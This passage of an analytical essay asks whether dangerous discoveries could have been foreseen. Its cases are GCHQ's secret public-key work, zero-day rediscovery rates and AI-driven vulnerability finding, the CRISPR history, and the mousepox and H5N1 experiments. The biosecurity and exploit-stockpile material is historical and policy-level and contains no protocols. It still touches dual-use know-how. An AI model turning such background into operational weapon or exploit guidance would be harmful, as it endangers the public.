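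Diffie and Hellman did not know about the secret work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ disclosed it only in December 1997. Ellis had died a few days earlier, according to Schneier's (1998) *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. The evidence for GCHQ's dates comes from papers GCHQ itself released, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

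The general idea is therefore a good example of a multiple. The later steps are less independent than they look, because Cocks was trying to solve Ellis's problem and the MIT group was trying to solve Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ took almost four years to turn the idea into a practical method, while the outside researchers took ten months. Once the problem was public, many more mathematicians could work on it.

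### What GCHQ expected

Ellis's history records no forecast of whether or when outsiders would find the idea. GCHQ could have argued either way in 1970. Ellis had thought the idea impossible until he read the Bell report, and outsiders presumably thought so too, which would discourage them from looking. But his proof had taken only a few minutes and used no secret mathematics, so an outsider who did look might find a proof quickly.

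The outsiders also did things that GCHQ had not foreseen. In 1977, Merkle and Hellman built another public-key system from the knapsack problem, the puzzle of finding which items in a set add up to a given total. Ellis says nobody in the closed community had anticipated it, though it turned out to be weak. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message, and Ellis describes no equivalent work at GCHQ.

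GCHQ does not seem to have used its lead much. In December 1977, eight months after the MIT group described RSA, Ellis wrote in an internal paper that people were now considering possible applications. The agency then kept the history secret for another twenty years, although outsiders had already published all three of its main results.

### Why a state needs the rediscovery rate

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. It is called a zero-day if the vendor has not yet released a fix. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the vendor, who will usually fix it for everyone. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

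The choice depends heavily on the rediscovery rate. Keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else is likely to find it, but it leaves the agency's own citizens exposed if criminals or a rival state will find it within months. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one.

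### Two measurements from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs that make use of a flaw. Their data came from a single private group, which they call BUSBY, and covered exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked whether anyone else had later made the underlying flaws public, and at the end of each year they removed the ones that had become known from the stock. In the median year, 5.76 per cent of the stock had become known. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

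In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used vendors' records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

Their first version, published in July 2017, put the rate at roughly 15 to 20 per cent within a year. But some of the duplicates in the Chrome records were repeat reports of the same flaw by Google's automatic testing system or by one person. The revised version of October 2017 gives 12.7 per cent overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. The OpenSSL figure of 3.5 per cent is based on only two duplicates.

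In the first version, Herr and colleagues also combined these rates with a guess about the size of the US stockpile, and suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the government had kept secret. They dropped that estimate from the revision because nobody outside the government knows what the flaws in its stockpile are like.

Even the lower figure of 5.76 per cent is about twice the 2 to 3 per cent per project at which scientists get scooped.

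### Why the two rates disagree

The two teams measured different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that skilled private researchers had chosen to keep, and asked whether the public later found them too. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that somebody had already reported, at least some of which were probably easier to find. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, showed a rediscovery rate of 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next most severe.

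Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the vendor published a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. They probably missed others because the records they used were poorly kept. In 2014, for example, two groups found the same serious flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Herr and colleagues also criticized the RAND data for being small and secret, which makes the result hard to check.

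BASIC, a security think tank, thought RAND's figure of 5.7 per cent looked too low. It objected that Ablon and Bogart had left out important third parties working on the same software, and that some of their dates relied on people's memories. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, welcomed the study, telling Motherboard that it brought hard data to a debate full of assertions (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

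Some of RAND's own figures suggest a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, using a model in which the risk is constant. Such a model implies a yearly risk of 1 − e<sup>−1/6.9</sup>, or about 13.5 per cent, which is close to the revised figure from Herr and colleagues. There are two likely reasons for the gap:

- The 5.76 per cent is a median of very uneven years, so a few years with many rediscoveries would hardly affect it.
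- The average lifetime may include some flaws that vanished when a vendor rewrote the program, without anyone finding them.

The true disagreement between the two studies could therefore be much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Neither study measured how often a rival intelligence agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what an agency most wants to know. Ablon and Bogart thought this overlap could be higher than the overlap they measured, because rivals use similar methods, or lower, because each group needs only a few flaws in any one product. A leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) provides some rare evidence. Other people had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, or 20 per cent. Herr and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into five cases when nobody knows how many flaws the agency held.

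### A stock of a hundred flaws

Suppose an agency holds 100 secret flaws, and each independently has the same chance p of being rediscovered within a year. The chance that somebody else finds at least one of them in that year is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>.

| Yearly rate | Expected number found in a year | Chance that others find at least one in a year | Chance that others find a given flaw within five years |
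|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 5.7 | 99.7% | 25% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 12.7 | over 99.99% | 49% |
| 15% (first version, low end) | 15 | over 99.99% | 56% |
| 20% (first version, high end) | 20 | over 99.99% | 67% |

An agency that holds many secret software flaws should expect others to find some of them every year, whichever estimate of the rediscovery rate is right. The rate matters much more when the agency is deciding whether to keep a particular flaw secret for five years.

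The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes one flaw, others rush to search the same part of the program. A new search method could also expose many flaws at once. Suppose the 100 flaws fall into ten groups of ten, and anyone who finds one flaw in a group finds them all. At 5.7 per cent a year, the agency would still lose 5.7 flaws a year on average, but the chance of losing any in a given year would fall to 44 per cent. When it did lose any, it would lose at least ten. An agency that had gone three years without a loss might wrongly conclude that its stock was safe.

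The people who find flaws aren't fully independent of each other either. Herr and colleagues note that well-known researchers hint on social media about where they are looking, so some apparent rediscoveries may come from two people following the same tip.

### When AI systems do the searching

Both studies predate the AI systems that now search software for flaws. The main public catalogue may list nearly 66,000 new flaws in 2026, mostly because of AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

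There is good anecdotal evidence that people using these systems find the same flaws. In March 2026, Willy Tarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct. Every day, different people using AI tools were reporting the same flaw, which he said had never happened before.

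In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the list. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new kernel documentation saying that several researchers often report the same AI-found flaw on the same day. The kernel's developers now require people to report such flaws publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. This makes sense if others with the same tools probably already know about the flaw.

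Controlled tests show less overlap. The benchmark *HoF-Bench* (2026) uses 95 public flaws that the company AISLE attributes to its AI systems. Other AI systems receive the relevant files and get credit only for finding exactly the same flaw. Together they found most of the 95, but no single run did. Running one system repeatedly found more flaws, and spreading the same number of runs across different models found still more, because the models did not all miss the same ones.

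*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a harder test on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Moonshot's Kimi K2 found none. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores may understate what current models can find. But both tests told the systems which files to search, which outsiders would normally have to work out for themselves.

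Nobody appears to have measured a yearly rediscovery rate for flaws AI systems find, or for older secret flaws now that such systems are searching for them. The Linux reports have no clear denominator for calculating a rate, and the tests do not measure rediscovery over a year. The rates from 2017 are probably too low for flaws that common AI tools can detect, but could still be about right for flaws those tools miss.

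*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models AI as a multiplier on the speed at which people find flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made outsiders five times as fast at finding the flaws in an agency's stock. One year would then carry the same risk as five years did before. The chance that outsiders would find a given flaw within a year would be about 25 per cent at RAND's rate and 49 per cent at the revised rate from Herr and colleagues. The paper's model also includes new flaws introduced by new code, so faster searching would not necessarily exhaust the supply.

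### The five questions

The table shows what an agency that already had the secret could have predicted about its discovery by others.

| Question | Public-key cryptography, for GCHQ in early 1974 | A secret software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Already known, except for digital signatures | Already known |
| By what means? | Mostly: GCHQ had the method with primes, but not the knapsack | Mostly: the flaw is the same, though others may find it with different tools |
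| When? | No | Only as a rate across many flaws |
| Who will make it? | No: several of the discoverers were students or newcomers to cryptography | Rarely: vendors, paid researchers, criminals or other states |
| How will people use it, and how will it spread? | Poorly: GCHQ was thinking of military keys, and it became a foundation of internet security | Partly: vendors fix flaws that people report, but secret use is hard to see |

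Discovery by others does not always lead to attacks. The Next Web reports that the security company VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws attributed to AI and found confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. That was roughly the rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026, although attackers may have used more of the flaws without anyone noticing. A secret can also leak without being rediscovered. One of the leaked NSA flaws enabled WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017.

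An agency can estimate how soon others will find the software flaws it keeps secret, because there are thousands of similar flaws and some have already been found twice. GCHQ had no comparable set of mathematical ideas in 1970. Even if it had known how often such ideas were rediscovered on average, it could have inferred little about public-key cryptography, which was protected mainly because nearly everyone believed it was impossible.

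## CRISPR gene editing

Unlike public-key cryptography, gene editing was a goal that many people openly pursued. Biologists had wanted to change chosen genes in living cells since the 1980s, and by 2005 they had a tool that could do it, though it was slow and difficult to use. Surprisingly, a much better tool came from research on how bacteria survive viruses.

### A bacterial defence

Some bacteria keep a record of past infections in their own DNA. A sequence of about 30 DNA letters repeats many times, and a different stretch of similar length, called a spacer, separates each repeat from the next. Many spacers are copied from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists call this arrangement CRISPR, for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats".

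The version that became an editing tool works like this:

1. A bacterium that survives a phage may insert a fragment of the phage's DNA into its own as a new spacer.
2. It copies the repeats and spacers into a long strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and cuts this into pieces with one spacer each.
3. Each piece pairs with another small RNA, and the two attach to a protein called Cas9.
4. If the same phage infects the cell again, Cas9 binds where the phage's DNA matches the spacer and cuts both strands. It cuts only beside a certain short sequence, which the repeats lack, so the bacterium does not destroy its own record.

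Cas9 can also cut DNA that does not come from a phage. A researcher can make an RNA that matches 20 letters of a chosen gene and put it into a cell along with Cas9, which then cuts the gene there. When the cell joins the broken ends, it often loses or adds a few letters, which can disable the gene. If the researcher also supplies a piece of DNA with a new sequence, the cell sometimes copies that sequence into the gap. To edit a different gene, the researcher only has to change the RNA's 20 letters.

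### The unexplained repeats

Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Japan reported the repeats in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 1987 but attached little importance to them. The review *From Origin to the Present* notes that other researchers also showed little interest.

The best-known history of what happened next is Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). Lander headed the Broad Institute, which was fighting the University of California over CRISPR patents, and Vence reports in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that the article did not disclose this. Genotopia's blog post *A Whig History of CRISPR* complains that Lander is generous to little-known researchers but oddly muted about Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, whose work was the basis of the rival patent claim. Lander's dates are easier to check and more trustworthy than his judgments about credit.

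Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe from the local salt marshes and reported them in 1993. A literature search led him to the Japanese paper. The two microbes were only distantly related, so he reasoned that the repeats must do something important, and he spent the next decade trying to find out what. By 2000 he had found them in 20 microbes. Other researchers wrongly guessed, with little evidence, that the repeats regulated genes or repaired DNA.

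In August 2003 Mojica compared 4,500 spacers with a public database of DNA sequences. Only 88 resembled anything in it, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. One strain of *E. coli* had a spacer that matched the phage P1, and biologists already knew that this strain resisted P1. Mojica had tried such a search before and found nothing, but the database had grown since then. Four journals rejected his paper, and it did not appear until February 2005.

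Two French groups published the same idea that year. One was Gilles Vergnaud's. The Ministry of Defence, his employer, had asked him to find ways of tracing dangerous germs because of fears about Iraqi biological weapons. His colleague Christine Pourcel noticed that some otherwise identical plague samples had different spacers. Four journals rejected their paper too, before it came out in March. The other group, Alexander Bolotin's at an agricultural research institute, published in September.

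The discovery of CRISPR's function was therefore a multiple, although very few people were working on it. All three groups needed a large enough collection of known virus sequences, which fits Merton's argument that discoveries follow from the state of knowledge. But knowing this would not have helped a guardian much. The French defence ministry employed one of the discoverers to look out for biological weapons, and the ministry could hardly have guessed from a paper about the history of plague bacteria that a new way of editing genes was coming.

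### From yogurt cultures to a cutting tool

The first experimental evidence of immunity came in 2007 from Danisco, a food company that sold bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese. Phages often ruined these cultures. Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and their colleagues exposed a vulnerable strain to two phages. The surviving bacteria had gained spacers that matched the phages, and those with more new spacers were more resistant. Without the gene for Cas9, the bacteria lost their resistance. The few phages that got past the defence each had a changed letter in the sequence that matched the spacer.

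In 2008 John van der Oost's group in the Netherlands designed spacers that made *E. coli* resistant to a phage of their choice. That year Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer, at Northwestern University, tested whether the defence attacked DNA or RNA. They interrupted the target with a sequence that cuts itself out of RNA but stays in DNA, so the RNA still matched the spacer but the DNA no longer did. The defence stopped working, so its target had to be DNA.

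Marraffini and Sontheimer wrote that the ability to destroy any chosen DNA sequence could have "considerable functional utility", especially if it worked outside bacteria. They also applied for a patent that covered editing the genes of more complex organisms, but they had too little experimental evidence and eventually abandoned the application.

Researchers found the missing parts over the next three years. Sylvain Moineau's group in Quebec showed in 2010 that Cas9 cuts DNA at a precise position. In 2011 Charpentier and Jörg Vogel reported the small RNA that pairs with the spacer's RNA, which they had found while cataloguing all the RNA in a bacterium. The same year, Virginijus Siksnys's group in Vilnius moved a complete CRISPR system into a distantly related bacterium, where it still worked.

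Two teams then made Cas9 cut DNA in a test tube at places they had chosen. Siksnys's team sent its paper to the journal *Cell* on 6 April 2012, and *Cell* rejected it six days later. Charpentier and Doudna sent theirs to *Science* on 8 June. They had also joined the two RNAs into one, which made the tool simpler. Their paper appeared on 28 June and Siksnys's on 4 September. Both teams pointed out that the method might be useful for editing genomes. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went only to Charpentier and Doudna.

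Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute began trying to use CRISPR in human cells after hearing a talk about it in February 2011. He submitted a paper on 5 October 2012, and George Church of Harvard submitted one three weeks later. *Science* published both on 3 January 2013. By the end of that month, Doudna's group and Jin-Soo Kim's group in Seoul had reported cutting DNA in human cells, and Keith Joung's group had reported editing zebrafish genes.

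These five groups were not fully independent. Charpentier and Doudna's paper had encouraged Church to start, and he knew about Zhang's efforts. Church then helped Doudna and gave Joung his design for the RNA. Even so, if any one of the five had given up, another would probably have reached the result within weeks. But in the 1990s, the field might have stalled for years if Mojica had lost interest.

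### What people could have foreseen

In the late 1980s biologists learned to change a chosen gene in mouse cells, but the method worked in only about one cell in a million. In the mid-1990s they found that it worked far more often if they first cut the DNA at the right place. From then on they knew they needed a reliable way to cut DNA at any place they chose.

Zinc-finger nucleases, which came into use around 2001, combine a protein that cuts DNA with another that researchers design to bind to the target sequence. By 2005 the company Sangamo had used them to correct a disease-causing mutation in human cells. TALENs, which followed in about 2011, work in a similar way and were easier to design. They still needed a new protein for each target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA.

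A forecaster in 2005 could have predicted with some confidence that gene editing would improve, but would naturally have looked to laboratories that designed proteins and had no good reason to look at a yogurt company. Marraffini and Sontheimer published their prediction in 2008, more than four years before anyone reported editing human cells with CRISPR. But biologists often end papers by suggesting practical uses, and most of these suggestions come to nothing. Researchers had already tried and failed to transfer another simple system from microbes into mammalian cells.

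Lander writes that experts were still sceptical in September 2012, because human DNA is packed around proteins inside a nucleus and there is about a thousand times as much of it as in a bacterium. He had reason to stress these doubts, since they made Zhang's achievement look less obvious. Dana Carroll, one of the sceptics he cites, warned that nothing guaranteed success but thought the method well worth trying.

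The US patent office had to rule on almost exactly this question. The University of California argued that using CRISPR in human cells was the obvious next step after using it in a test tube, and noted that several groups had succeeded within months. The office's appeal board rejected this argument in February 2017. It agreed that the many attempts showed that scientists had wanted to try, but said this did not show that they had reasonably expected to succeed. A federal court upheld the decision in 2018.

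The board's distinction is useful for judging multiples. Several teams may attempt something because the reward would be large, even if each thinks it will probably fail. But the attempts alone would have given a guardian enough reason to start preparing in the autumn of 2012.

### How fast it spread

Much of the spread went through Addgene, a nonprofit that stores plasmids and mails them to laboratories. Plasmids are small circles of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Genetic Literacy Project's *Fueling CRISPR* (2018) reports that scientists could order Zhang's plasmids for $65 each. The patent fight did not hinder the spread because, as MIT Technology Review explains, patents don't directly restrict what basic scientists can do.

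Addgene's CRISPR collection began in 2012 with 28 plasmids from three laboratories. By June 2018 it had supplied more than 100,000 plasmids to 3,400 laboratories, according to *Addgene keeps flow of CRISPR plasmids fast and affordable* (2018). Shepard, in *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats*, counts 326,557 requests up to the end of 2025, nearly half of them from the United States. Requests have averaged roughly 30,000 a year since mid-2018, and the yearly number has stopped growing. PubMed lists a little over a hundred papers from 2012 that mention CRISPR and several thousand from 2018.

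Addgene orders overstate how many people can use CRISPR well. *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats* (Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2018) cites a study by Thompson and Zyontz that compared these orders with published papers. Very few of the researchers who experimented with CRISPR got publishable results. Those who worked near Berkeley or the Broad Institute did better, probably because some of the necessary skill is hard to learn from a paper.

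| Event | Date | Time since January 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of edited human embryos | April 2015 | 2 years 3 months |
| US threat assessment lists genome editing | February 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| First patient receives CRISPR-edited cells | October 2016 | 3 years 9 months |
| Announcement of the first edited babies | November 2018 | 5 years 10 months |
| First US approval of a CRISPR treatment | December 2023 | 10 years 11 months |
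| First treatment designed for one patient | 2025 | About 12 years |

### Forecasts of treatments

In late 2015 Editas, a company founded by several CRISPR pioneers, said it hoped to begin a human trial in 2017 for an inherited form of blindness. It treated its first patient in early 2020. Doctors in Chengdu had already used an easier method in October 2016, when they edited a cancer patient's immune cells outside the body and injected them back. An observer who followed only Editas would have expected the first use of CRISPR in humans later than it happened, and the first treatment for blindness earlier.

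Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment to win US approval, also involves editing cells outside the body. Doctors take blood-forming cells from people with sickle cell disease or a related disorder, edit the cells and return them. In the summer of 2026 regulators extended the approval to children as young as two. The treatment has spread far more slowly than CRISPR did as a laboratory tool. About 300 patients began the process in 2025 and about half as many had their first cells collected, according to BioSpace's *Vertex’s Casgevy becomes first approved gene therapy for young kids*.

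In 2025 doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a drug they had designed for his own mutation. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* says he was thriving nearly a year later. The US Food and Drug Administration has since proposed that one application could cover many such custom treatments, as BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* reports. One company had hoped to make these treatments but closed in March 2026, reportedly because an earlier version of the rules did not go far enough.

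Some of the more exotic hopes have also come true. Church wanted to edit pigs so that people could safely receive their organs, and in 2024 surgeons in Boston gave a living patient a kidney from a pig edited with CRISPR. He and others also hoped to fight malaria with gene drives, edited genes that spread through a population because nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit them. But nobody is known to have released one into the wild.

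### Forecasts of misuse

In February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, included genome editing in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction in his annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. He warned that research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from Western ones "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents, and that the technology was cheap, widely available and developing quickly. He added that researchers would probably still have difficulty making the changes they wanted. Gronlund (2018), in *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare*, notes that the subject appeared again in 2017 and 2022.

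The warning came three years after the method worked in human cells, so it was a response to the invention rather than a forecast of it. It is also hard to score for accuracy because it included no specific weapon, country or date.

Some scientists thought an amateur could build a gene drive in a garage without anyone noticing. Analysts asked whether CRISPR would make germs resistant to antibiotics or disguise one disease as another. In autumn 2016, President Obama's science advisers called for a new biodefence strategy to deal with such technologies.

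No one is publicly known to have used CRISPR to make a biological weapon. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had expected the danger to be smaller than the warnings suggested. They point out that officials had been predicting genetically engineered weapons since the 1980s, with little evidence that the predictions had come true. Soviet scientists did engineer antibiotic-resistant strains of one pathogen, but the strains became less virulent. Even some senior US intelligence analysts told Vogel they doubted that CRISPR posed a near-term threat.

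One obstacle they stress is that Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place. There are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, and the human genome has only about 6 billion places where one could start, counting both strands, so an exact match in the wrong place is very unlikely. But Cas9 can also cut where a few letters differ. About 32,600 sequences differ from a given target by three letters or fewer, and in a random genome they would occur in roughly 180 places, about 11 of them next to the short sequence that Cas9 needs. Real genomes are not random and Cas9 does not cut at many near matches, so the number of errors varies a lot, and choosing a good target takes skill.

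At the time it was hard to tell how serious these errors were. In 2017 Schaefer and colleagues reported nearly 1,400 unexpected single-letter changes in edited mice, and shares in the two largest companies developing CRISPR treatments fell almost 15 per cent in a day. The study had used only two edited mice and one for comparison, and the journal retracted it in 2018. But within months three other papers reported large deletions and rearrangements.

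A guardian looking for the next editing tool would also have had a false alarm. In May 2016, Chunyu Han's laboratory in China reported that a protein called NgAgo could edit human genes more accurately than Cas9. In an online survey, only 9 of 105 researchers said they could get it to work, and the journal later retracted the paper.

Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scepticism looks right so far, but the evidence for it is limited. A state could hide a weapons programme for decades, as the Soviet Union did, and the warnings may have encouraged precautions. The technical obstacles are also shrinking. Regulators now approve CRISPR treatments for small children, which they would do only if skilled teams could control editing errors.

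Biologists had foreseen the best-known misuse of CRISPR. In early 2015 Doudna and others urged scientists not to edit embryos that would become babies. That April, researchers in Guangzhou reported the first edited human embryos, chosen because they could not develop to birth. Clapper's assessment also mentioned the worry about embryo editing. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

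Forecasters had predicted the act but not who would carry it out. He Jiankui was not prominent in the field, and a few American scientists who knew of his plans did not make them public. Clapper's emphasis on countries with different standards was only partly right, because He had trained in the United States and the court found that he had broken Chinese law.

### The five questions

| Question | 2005 | 2011 | 2013 |
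|---|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Predictable as a goal: easier gene editing, though nobody connected it with CRISPR | Cut chosen DNA in bacteria, and perhaps edit genes in animals and people | Already known: edit genes in many organisms |
| By what means? | No: better designed proteins looked likeliest | Mostly: the main parts were known, but they might not work in human cells | Already known |
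| When? | No | Within several years, if at all | Research at once; treatments about a decade later, which was slower than some expected |
| Who will make it? | No | A short list of CRISPR researchers, plus a few gene-editing specialists who had yet to join them | Already known for the tool; almost unpredictable for any particular use |
| How will people use it, and how will it spread? | Partly: research and medicine, as with older tools | The same, but not how fast it would spread | Largely for medicine and embryo editing; still uncertain for weapons |

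Most of the answers became clearer over these eight years, but it became harder to say who might do something dangerous. In 2011 an inspector could have visited nearly every laboratory that worked on CRISPR. By the time He Jiankui edited embryos, thousands of laboratories had the materials. The discovery of nuclear fission was also public in 1939, but building a bomb required an industry to process uranium, which was much easier to monitor than shipments of $65 plasmids.

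## Dangerous findings that researchers did not expect

Biologists foresaw some ways people might misuse CRISPR, but other researchers did not realize their work was dangerous until they saw the results or someone asked about misuse. The best-known example began with an attempt to control mice.

### A contraceptive for mice

Plagues of mice damage Australian farms, and in the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues hoped to control them with an infectious contraceptive. They altered the mousepox virus so that it would make female mice infertile. When this didn't work well enough, they made a further change meant to strengthen the immune response against the mice's own eggs.

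The new virus killed the mice instead. It even killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and mice that had recently been vaccinated. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that a similar change might let smallpox get past its vaccine.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government did not object, and the paper came out in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. The government's main reason, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), was that another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Others thought the paper could only help an attacker. Some experts welcomed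 it as proof that a smallpox vaccine was not enough, and it encouraged work on drugs.

A news article in *New Scientist* drew a burst of publicity, and there was more after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn. The Federation of American Scientists reports that CSIRO, the national science agency, stopped giving interviews and ended the contraceptive project early.

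The danger may have been smaller than the publicity suggested. In the blog post *Creation of a killer poxvirus*, a virologist points out that the altered virus killed mice that researchers had injected with it. He suspects it would have spread poorly among wild mice, because added genes tend to slow a virus's growth.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

The result shocked the researchers, but within weeks of the announcement, *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), in the biotechnology industry publication BioCentury, described the virus's lethality as unsurprising given what immunologists knew. That September, two scientists from the same institution as one of the research groups published a reply in the *Journal of Virology* titled *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (Müllbacher and Lobigs, 2001). They accepted that it is generally hard to predict how altering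 a virus will affect its virulence, but argued that this case was predictable.

Both judgments came after the result, which makes them vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. People who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent, although he had asked them to judge from the same account. People told of a different ending rated that ending as more likely than people who did not know the ending did.

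Experts who say they could have predicted a result may be sincere but wrong, so evidence from before the result is useful. In the mousepox case, the team had mentioned in its proposal that the altered virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but called this unlikely because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant. Jackson also recalled that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a different pox virus. But the two committees that reviewed the proposal raised no concerns beyond routine containment.

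Müllbacher and Lobigs were therefore at least partly right. The team had named a lethal virus as a possible outcome, and published evidence should have made them take it more seriously. It is less clear that anyone had predicted the deaths of vaccinated mice, which caused most of the alarm about smallpox.

A better test would use experts who do not know what happened. Immunologists could be given twenty proposals for virus experiments from the 1990s, including the mousepox one, and asked for the chance that each would produce a more dangerous virus. An estimate of 30 per cent for the mousepox proposal would support the claim that the result was predictable if the others averaged 3 per cent, but would give it little support if they averaged 25 per cent, because the experts would then be worried about most of the experiments. It would be hard to find immunologists who hadn't heard of the mousepox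 case, so it would be easier to run the test on new proposals and wait for the results.

The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose two of 1,000 proposals will produce a dangerous surprise, and a committee flags both of them along with a tenth of the harmless ones. Its coverage is complete, but it has to examine about 102 proposals and its hit rate is only 2 per cent. That might still be worthwhile, since the burden of a review is small compared with that of an epidemic. The mousepox committees could have applied such a rule, because the team had told them what might go wrong, but they had nobody like Müllbacher or Lobigs to say that "unlikely" was too reassuring.

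### Two influenza studies with the same result

The scientists who altered bird flu a decade later knew from the start that the subject was dangerous. The H5N1 strain had infected people who handled poultry and often killed them, but it did not spread easily between people. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. That is a fatality rate of about 53 per cent, although they print 58. The true rate is probably lower, because doctors are less likely to test people with mild infections. The 1918 influenza had a fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent and killed at least 50 million people.

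Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether H5N1 could become contagious among mammals. Some virologists doubted it, because the virus had infected people for years without starting a pandemic. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, note that researchers had already been trying for some time, without success, to design a version that spread through the air.

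In 2011 both teams, working independently and with different types of experiment, made altered viruses that spread between laboratory mammals. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though never all in the same one, which suggested that a similar virus might arise naturally.

More than one group reached the result independently. Like the search for neutrons in 1939, it answered a question that specialists could have written down in advance, though they could not have said what the answer would be. A guardian didn't need to know the answer, because it was obvious that a yes would be dangerous. The US government had funded the work, so it could have asked for a security review before the experiments began. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that dual use was largely ignored until the argument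 over these papers.

That argument began after both teams had submitted their papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing them in full. Supporters of publication said that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Opponents feared that the details would make it much easier for an attacker to create such a virus, and many thought the scientists should never have done the work. The Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict Fouchier's paper, and influenza researchers agreed to pause similar experiments. After consultations at the World Health Organization, the board changed its mind and recommended publishing revised versions, which appeared in 2012. Researchers later resumed most of the work, under new rules for vetting proposals before funding them.

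Jefferson and colleagues think people read too much into both virus results. They point out that the mousepox team did not plan to make a lethal virus and that the influenza researchers did not choose which mutations arose, so neither case shows that scientists can design a new pathogen to specification. Turning a laboratory virus into a weapon would also take much more work. This is a fair answer to claims that terrorists can now design diseases at will, but it is less reassuring about accidents, since a virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone designed it. Imperiale and Casadevall found that the debate had moved from deliberate misuse towards laboratory safety.

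### A drug-design model and toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to suggest molecules for new drugs and predict their effects, including whether they would be toxic, so that chemists could avoid the harmful ones. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company's scientists to speak at a conference about how people might misuse such technology.

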